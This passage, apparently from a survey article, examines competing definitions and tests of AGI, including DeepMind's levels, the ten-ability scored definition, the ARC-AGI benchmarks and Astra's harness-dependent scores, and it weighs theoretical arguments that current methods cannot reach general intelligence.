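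The companies gave up on the idea six months later, in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The announcement does not mention AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. So two companies with a strong financial interest in a workable test ended up using dates. OpenAI's president spoke of an AGI era that September, but no payment in the published terms depended on whether he was right.

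### DeepMind's levels and their 2026 successor

*Levels of AGI*, the 2023 proposal from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system on breadth and on depth. Breadth is either narrow or general. Depth has five levels, based on comparison with people:

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
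| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso. Chatbots of about 2024 were general but only Emerging, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. They object that the scheme has nothing between narrow and general, and propose five grades of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats the criticism. The levels also came without a fixed list of tasks, so two examiners could place the same system differently.

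The June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* takes AGI to mean the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. It judges current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and expects the first AGI to already be superhuman at many things. This makes sense if a system's weakest abilities determine when it counts as AGI, because its strongest will have passed the human median long before.

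In March 2026, DeepMind published a fuller proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Examiners would give a system and a sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, without calculating an overall score.

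The sample would be representative adults who finished secondary school, whereas *Levels of AGI* used skilled adults. That makes the test easier on some tasks, but requiring a system to beat the median on all ten faculties makes it harder again. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, though still less than half. A system that just passes would therefore have more even abilities than a typical person.

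Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems because they think existing tests are inadequate, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build better tests. The framework leaves out touch and smell, treats speed separately, and measures what a system can do rather than what it tends to do.

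### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it publishes scores on a test of that definition. The test covers ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

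| Ability | Part of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
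| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

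Each score is a sum of smaller ones. GPT-5's 7 for reasoning came from full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, plus half marks for induction. It got nothing for adaptation, which covers tasks like sorting cards by a rule the player must infer from being told "right" or "wrong". For retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

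The framework specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, and people do the grading. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals. They leave out job skills and physical abilities, and their examples are all in English. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in a standard version of the theory of human abilities, and notes that the scored definition excludes six physical or sensory ones.

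Seven months before this paper, Dan Hendrycks wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that the term AGI was "not very useful". They recommended watching for specific dangerous abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. The later paper does not really reverse this, since it treats AI capable of causing a pandemic or waging cyberwarfare as a separate category that might arrive before AGI.

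The zero for memory storage depends on whether the grader is testing a model or a product. Developers can give a model a very long text to work from, or software that looks up old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this can go wrong, because a system that searches the web for a historical date has not shown that it remembers it. An assistant that keeps good notes could therefore fail on memory under one framework and do well under the other, even if the graders agreed about what it did.

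### What the average hides

Expressed as percentages of full marks, GPT-5's scores give an arithmetic mean of

$$A = \frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30)^{1/10} = 0$$

If GPT-5 had scored 100 on everything except memory storage, $A$ would have risen to 90 and $G$ would still have been 0. If only its memory storage score had risen, from 0 to 10, $A$ would have gone up by one point, to 58, and $G$ would have gone up to about 49.

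Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, made this criticism soon after the scores appeared. He argues that an arithmetic mean wrongly lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16, which differs from the calculation above because he replaced the zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from returning zero. The result depends on the number chosen, and a floor of 1 per cent would have given about 39.

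His preferred measure is less sensitive to this. It uses a family of means,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean, $p$ close to 0 gives the geometric mean, and lower values punish weak scores even more. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and gets 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. The 24 would be about 22 with no floor at all. He also points out that 24 is closer than 57 to GPT-5's scores on a hard puzzle benchmark, but the two percentages measure different things, so their being close is weak evidence.

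It is not obvious that one zero should cancel all the other scores. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, but few people would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned that a system scoring 90 per cent overall with no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and recommended reporting all ten scores.

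The choice of mean doesn't change the final verdict, because either mean reaches 100 only when every ability does, but it greatly affects forecasts. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a straight line through their totals reaches 100 early in 2029. A straight line through their memory scores stays at zero. Neither is a good forecast, but the first would hide the lack of progress on memory, which is the problem that most needs solving.

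### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet's objection to all such lists is that skill at a task says little about intelligence, since a developer can build the skill in or buy it with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The core of his formula is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

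Under Chollet's definition, a system scores well if it starts with little knowledge, practises little, and still masters situations very unlike those it has met. He defined these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same problem for the same reason. Chollet published a set of puzzles as a practical substitute.

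Each puzzle in that first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and little knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple geometry. LeGris and colleagues found in *H-ARC* (2024) that people averaged 76 per cent on the easier public set and 64 per cent on the harder one. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 76 per cent in December 2024, and 88 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96 per cent.

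ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It kept the earlier format but used puzzles that combine several rules. The designers included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the people they tested scored about 60 per cent on average. Fourati reports that two versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10 and 18 per cent. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54 per cent in December 2025, and Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 85 per cent two months later.

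ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover what the controls do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes tests on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. It reports that humans can solve every game. The test also counts actions, as a measure of how much experience a player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

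### Why Astra has two scores

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's results in September depended heavily on the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

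A game can take hundreds of moves, spread over many separate requests to the model. In the standard harness, only the notes the model chose to write carry over between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that they still fit. With the adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This suggests that much of Astra's difficulty with the standard harness came from a lack of continuity between moves. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

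Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already argued that the official harness was holding Sol back. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, then gave the 99.9 per cent figure. Many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like change was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still a very large gain for one model generation.

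The right score depends on the purpose. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the people in the baseline study kept their train of thought between moves, so in that respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with humans. However, outsiders cannot read the hidden reasoning the adapter carries forward.

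ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need more actions than people even after they could solve the games. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The sceptical expectation was therefore wrong on the measure meant to capture efficient learning. However, the count covers only actions taken during the game, so it excludes everything Astra learned in training, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's ratio. It also excludes energy use. The foundation estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

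### What passing a test shows

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, its designers said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but still does not claim that it is AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Passing one test removes only one reason to doubt that a system meets this definition, whereas failing a fair test is enough to show that it does not.

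How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a system without general intelligence was to pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is an AGI, and that an AGI would pass the test 95 per cent of the time. If other systems would pass only 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the 10 per cent to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 68\%$$

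If other systems would pass half the time, it rises only to about 17 per cent. So an enthusiast and a sceptic can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same perfect score if they disagree about how easily a narrower system could have got it.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

This explains part of the argument that followed Astra's release. ARC Prize and OpenAI do not dispute the scores. Greg Brockman's remark about an AGI era and Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived did not come with a definition, so neither claim can be tested against what Astra does. Gary Marcus, who disputed within days that Astra was AGI, did have a published standard to point to, the ten-ability definition he co-authored.

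Other disagreements are mostly about what "AGI" means, and could remain even if both sides accepted the same test results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, as he had argued in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. In DeepMind's terms, he counts Emerging AGI as AGI, while *From AGI to ASI* requires Competent AGI.

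Ben Goertzel's complaint is partly a factual claim. He has used Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Mathematicians or designers could test this by judging its work without knowing who made it. Two other factual questions are whether a system can use on Friday what it learned on Monday, and whether it can do a particular office job for a month without supervision. Having both sides predict the result of such a trial is useful because, if they predict the same result, they are only arguing about what to call the system.

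### Moving goalposts and bad tests

Sceptics have a reputation for changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser agrees that the field used to redefine the boundary after each advance to keep machines outside it, but he thinks AI companies are now trying to erase it. The companies have changed their standards too. OpenAI first defined AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work. In one contract the definition reportedly became a profit figure, and it was later removed from the contract.

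A sceptic may have a good reason to abandon a test. People stopped treating chess as decisive after learning that a narrow system was quite likely to pass. The same happened with ARC-AGI-1. In the 2020 contest, programs that mostly tried out huge numbers of possible rules together solved about half of the private puzzles. This was evidence of poor construct validity four years before o3 did well on the benchmark, so replacing it with ARC-AGI-2 was not just a response to o3's success.

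The complaint about construct validity is much weaker when a sceptic makes it only after a machine passes and cannot say how the machine passed without the ability in question. The sceptic could answer well by showing that small, irrelevant changes to the puzzles make the system fail, but not by simply announcing a harder test. The ARC-AGI series carries some risk of this, because its designers intend to keep finding things that people can do and machines cannot. The designers are open about this, but a sceptic who relies on the series should say how long they would have to search without success before the sceptic would concede.

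A written definition does not fully solve the problem either. Hendrycks and colleagues let graders use the best tests available at the time of grading, which protects against companies training on the questions. But the marks could then become harder to earn while the definition stays the same.

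## Theoretical arguments that current methods cannot reach general intelligence

Several researchers claim to have a proof, or an argument nearly as strong, that current methods cannot produce AGI. Such a proof would make most of this testing unnecessary. Their mathematics is mostly sound, and critics mainly dispute whether the assumptions describe real AI systems.

### Whether learning from human behaviour is intractable

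The most ambitious proof is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to show that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy".

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For an intractable problem, the number of steps eventually outgrows any such power. If the number of steps doubled with every extra bit of input, a 20-bit problem would take about a million steps and a 100-bit problem about $10^{30}$, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

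The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can sample examples of human behaviour that contain no errors, and may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with a behaviour $b$. The examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In each situation, a set $B_s$ of all the possible behaviours $B$ counts as human-like. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit $K$, for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies

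$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, and can shrink as situations get more complicated, though no faster than one over a fixed power of $n$. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing scores 1 per cent, and 1.1 per cent might be enough to pass. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirement this weak on purpose, because if meeting it is intractable, building a convincing human mind should be too.

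They then show that a solution would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be intractable on standard assumptions. In that problem, somebody supplies strings labelled 0 or 1 and makes a promise. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The proof goes as follows:

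1. Suppose that a tractable learning method $M$ solves the engineer's problem.
2. Give $M$ the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that $M$ produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect predictor exists, $M$ will have found something better than guessing, perhaps a program that is right 51 per cent of the time. If none exists, the best program will score about 50 per cent. A test on 100,000 fresh examples can tell these apart.
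5. $M$ would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts the known result. So $M$ cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 2. The engineer wanted a method that learns human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour extremely well and still be useless on examples from other distributions, so step 2 works only if $M$ can learn from every such distribution. The theorem then shows that no tractable method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

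Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well with "human behaviour" replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. It would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done this since 2012. His even simpler example is learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict $\mathcal{D}$ to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, but this is too weak. It allows labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn the pattern from examples. Human behaviour is much more orderly. For instance, people playing chess mostly make legal moves.

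Finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable might repair the proof. One candidate is encryption, which people can carry out with pen and paper, but Guerzhoy doubts that this would help much. People write down their intermediate steps, and learning becomes easier if the data include them. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, so it would be strange to demand that an AI do so. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Some image networks succeed partly because their design favours patterns that suit natural images, and a design that suits human behaviour might exist too.

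Guerzhoy does not prove that AGI is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. But without a link between human behaviour and the hard distributions, the theorem gives no particular reason to think AGI is unattainable.

### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun's best-known argument concerns the autoregressive design of LLMs, in which each token depends on the tokens already generated. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed". He repeated this in New York in September 2025 and added that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

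Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

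Dividing the error rate by ten lets the model write about ten times as much with the same reliability. For any fixed error rate, the chance of success still falls towards zero as the output gets longer, but real tasks have a finite length. The formula does not imply that $e$ will stop falling before it is low enough for the tasks people care about.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and errors are unrecoverable. The last assumption makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability $r$. In the long run it is on the right track a fraction $r/(e+r)$ of the time. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that is 91 per cent, whether the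 answer has a thousand steps or a million. Miranda proposes to test whether this describes real systems better than the formula does, but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

A model can recover from errors most easily when software can check its work, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-step proof with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step. If the checker runs only on finished proofs, the model will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If the checker runs every 100 steps and the model rewrites only the part that failed, each part takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole proof takes about 2,700 steps, even though the error rate per step is the same.

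Many jobs lack such a checker, and some mistakes are permanent, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person. But an imperfect checker still helps a lot. If it catches and repairs 99 per cent of errors, an error rate of 1 per cent per step falls to 0.01 per cent, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps rises from almost nothing to 90 per cent.

Errors probably aren't independent either. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) rejects the simple formula because transformers, the kind of network behind most LLMs, process tokens repeatedly through the same fixed matrices, so their errors are correlated. If errors cluster in a few bad answers, more of the other answers are entirely correct. But a model that keeps making the same mistake will probably repeat it when asked to retry.

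Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few tokens matter much. They cite a study in which about 9 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant context, and they replace LeCun's formula with

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 are key, each with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the others are always right, success is 40 per cent. But if $k$ remains 9 per cent of the length, success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The more optimistic conclusion needs $k$ to grow more slowly than $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, and that it may eventually stop growing, but they concede that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates together on one benchmark.

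*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result about long outputs by assuming that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the correct one. This assumption makes sense if the aim is to reproduce a text exactly, but it excludes a model that writes "that was wrong" and starts again.

A better version of LeCun's worry concerns training. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a case of behaviour cloning, in which a system copies recorded actions. A self-driving car trained this way may drift slightly, reach a position no recorded driver was in, and drift further. Similarly, the finished text used to pretrain an LLM contains few examples of someone noticing and fixing the kind of mistake the LLM makes. Reinforcement learning helps because the model practises on its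 own outputs, including its mistakes, and is rewarded when it recovers and gets the right answer. This version of the argument is therefore much stronger against pretraining alone than against current methods, which also use reinforcement learning.

Time horizons provide a rough test of the constant error rate. Let $h$ be the 50 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute of a task, success on a task of length $t$ is $0.5^{t/h}$. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

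$$\frac{t}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of 289 minutes. With a constant error rate, its 80 per cent horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. Claude was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its performance on long ones would suggest. Equivalently, it was better at long tasks than its record on short ones would suggest, since an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50 per cent horizon of only 84 minutes if the error rate were constant.

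This comparison is evidence against a single constant error rate for all of METR's tasks, but it does not show that Claude corrects its errors. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 50 per cent horizon of 2,000 minutes, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent horizon of 30 minutes. Suppose also that the error rate is constant within each half and that no error is ever repaired. The 50 per cent horizon for the whole set is then about 134 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon about 22, a ratio of 0.16. Differences between tasks could therefore produce much of the gap. METR's range of uncertainty for the 289 minutes also ran from under two hours to over twenty.

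### Form without meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate with it. Those intentions usually concern something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained on nothing else has no way to discover the intentions behind them.

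Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen any of the things they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It copes with small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller also imagine a system that reads every program written in Java without seeing what the programs do. They argue that it could learn to write code that looks right, but not to predict what the code will output.

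Bender and Koller's argument assumes that the training data contain only form, and they accept that other data could change the result. Some Java code, for example, includes tests that specify a program's correct output for a particular input, and a learner could get some of the meaning from those. Developers now supply much more of this kind of data, including images, sound, and rewards for code that passes its tests.

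A sceptic could reply that an image file is also a string of numbers, and so is still form rather than meaning. But signals from the retina are also only patterns of nerve activity. If these patterns can ground meaning for people, the sceptic needs to explain why similar patterns cannot do so for a machine. One possible answer is that people act and observe the consequences. Current models can do this too when they run code or use a computer, though they have much less experience than people of acting in the physical world.

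The argument also assumes that form does not reveal enough about the world. Guerzhoy disputes this, and has argued elsewhere that the history of physics is evidence about whether a learner with suitable inductive biases could predict physical processes. For example, physicists inferred that atoms exist long before anyone could see one.

Bender and Koller put the question about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and its advice was useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice, so a failure that seemed to illustrate the lack of meaning can disappear as models improve. This does not refute the thought experiment, because chatbots are trained on many accounts of bears, while the octopus could learn only from two people's messages. A defender may be right that the sensible advice still involves no understanding, but we can no longer use that claim to tell which tasks a machine cannot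 do.

In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defended next-token prediction by comparing it to evolution, in which a simple rule about leaving offspring led to great complexity. He pointed out that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. LeCun agreed that LLMs are useful and have superhuman knowledge of text, but said they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. In April 2026, he similarly said that machines fool people into thinking they are smart by manipulating language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

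### How much data a child sees

LeCun supports this view with a calculation, which the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức sets out. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in their first four years, and visual information reaches the brain at about 2 megabytes per second. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each.

$$\text{Child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\text{ MB} \approx 115\text{ terabytes}$$

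$$\text{Model: } 20\text{ trillion} \times 3\text{ bytes} = 60\text{ terabytes}$$

In the lecture that PPC Land describes, LeCun estimated that a young child has seen 110 terabytes of data and an LLM 90. He concludes that more text will not make up for the LLM's lack of experience of the world. The difference depends heavily on the assumed rate of visual input. In early 2024, LeCun assumed 20 megabytes per second and concluded that the child had seen about 50 times as much data as the model.

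The obvious objection is that counting raw bytes does not measure information, which in information theory depends on how hard the data are to predict. At 2 megabytes per second, an hour spent looking at a blank wall produces 7.2 gigabytes, but a short sentence could describe nearly all of it. One moment of vision is usually very like the next, so most of the bytes add little information. Text is also repetitive, but much less so.

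LeCun has answered that redundancy is useful, because a learner discovers structure by predicting one part of the data from another. Random noise supports his point, since it has no redundancy and nobody can learn anything from it. But his point also means that byte count is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from data, so the calculation cannot show that a child's experience is worth more than the text a model is trained on.

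People who are born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. They may learn the same things about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement, but if so, they learn them from far fewer bytes.

Even if a learner needed visual data, developers could provide it. People reportedly upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours takes about half an hour. LeCun's stronger objection is that the methods that work for text do not work for video. According to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of one of his talks, his reason is that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially and only one is correct.

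Predicting what comes next is manageable for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token continuations, but an LLM makes only ten predictions, each a set of probabilities over 100,000 options. The possible next frames of a video are too numerous to list in this way. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA may be a better way to learn from video, but that would not show that other methods cannot work.

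The calculation also weakens Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet. If LeCun's figures are meaningful, an ordinary four-year-old has already taken in a comparable amount of data.

### Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable

An LLM hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli claim to prove that this will always happen. They number all the models that a computer could list, and all the possible questions. They then make up a set of "correct" answers. The answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from those of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question, so model 5 is wrong from question 5 onwards.

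The proof is valid, but it uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it applies to any computer program. It also does not show how often a model will be wrong on questions people ask, because the correct answers were chosen to make the models fail, and there is no reason to expect the answers to questions in medicine or history to follow that pattern. Since each question has only one acceptable answer, a model that replies "I don't know" also counts as hallucinating.

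Adam Kalai and colleagues study a more realistic case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model, which has had only pretraining, should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many facts the data missed, just as a naturalist who has seen many butterfly species only once can expect to find many more. When a model has never seen a birthday, a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right.

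Kalai and colleagues explicitly deny that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A program that looked up answers in a reliable database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They blame the tests that developers use for part of the problem, since most give a wrong answer the same zero as no answer, and so reward guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three. A model that was right with probability $p$ would gain from answering only if

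$$p - 3(1-p) > 0$$

which means only if $p$ is above 75 per cent.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also proves an upper limit on how well a model can perform a generative task. The limit holds for any model, so it would apply to LeCun's preferred designs as much as to the LLMs he criticises. Such a general limit is not by itself a reason to think that current methods fall short of human intelligence, because humans are fallible too.

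### Arguments against any thinking computer

Some arguments, if they worked, would rule out AGI on any computer. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published one in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed how to construct a statement $G$ for any set of axioms and rules $F$ that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. $G$ in effect means "$F$ cannot prove this statement". If $F$ is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true.

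Now suppose that a machine using $F$ could prove everything a human mathematician can. The mathematician constructs $G$ for that machine and sees that $G$ is true, but the machine cannot prove $G$, which contradicts the supposition.

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician sees that $G$ is true. The mathematician can prove only that $G$ is true if $F$ is consistent, and the machine can prove that as well. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that $F$ is consistent. If $F$ is meant to describe a whole human mind, nobody is in a position to know this, and people sometimes contradict themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument.

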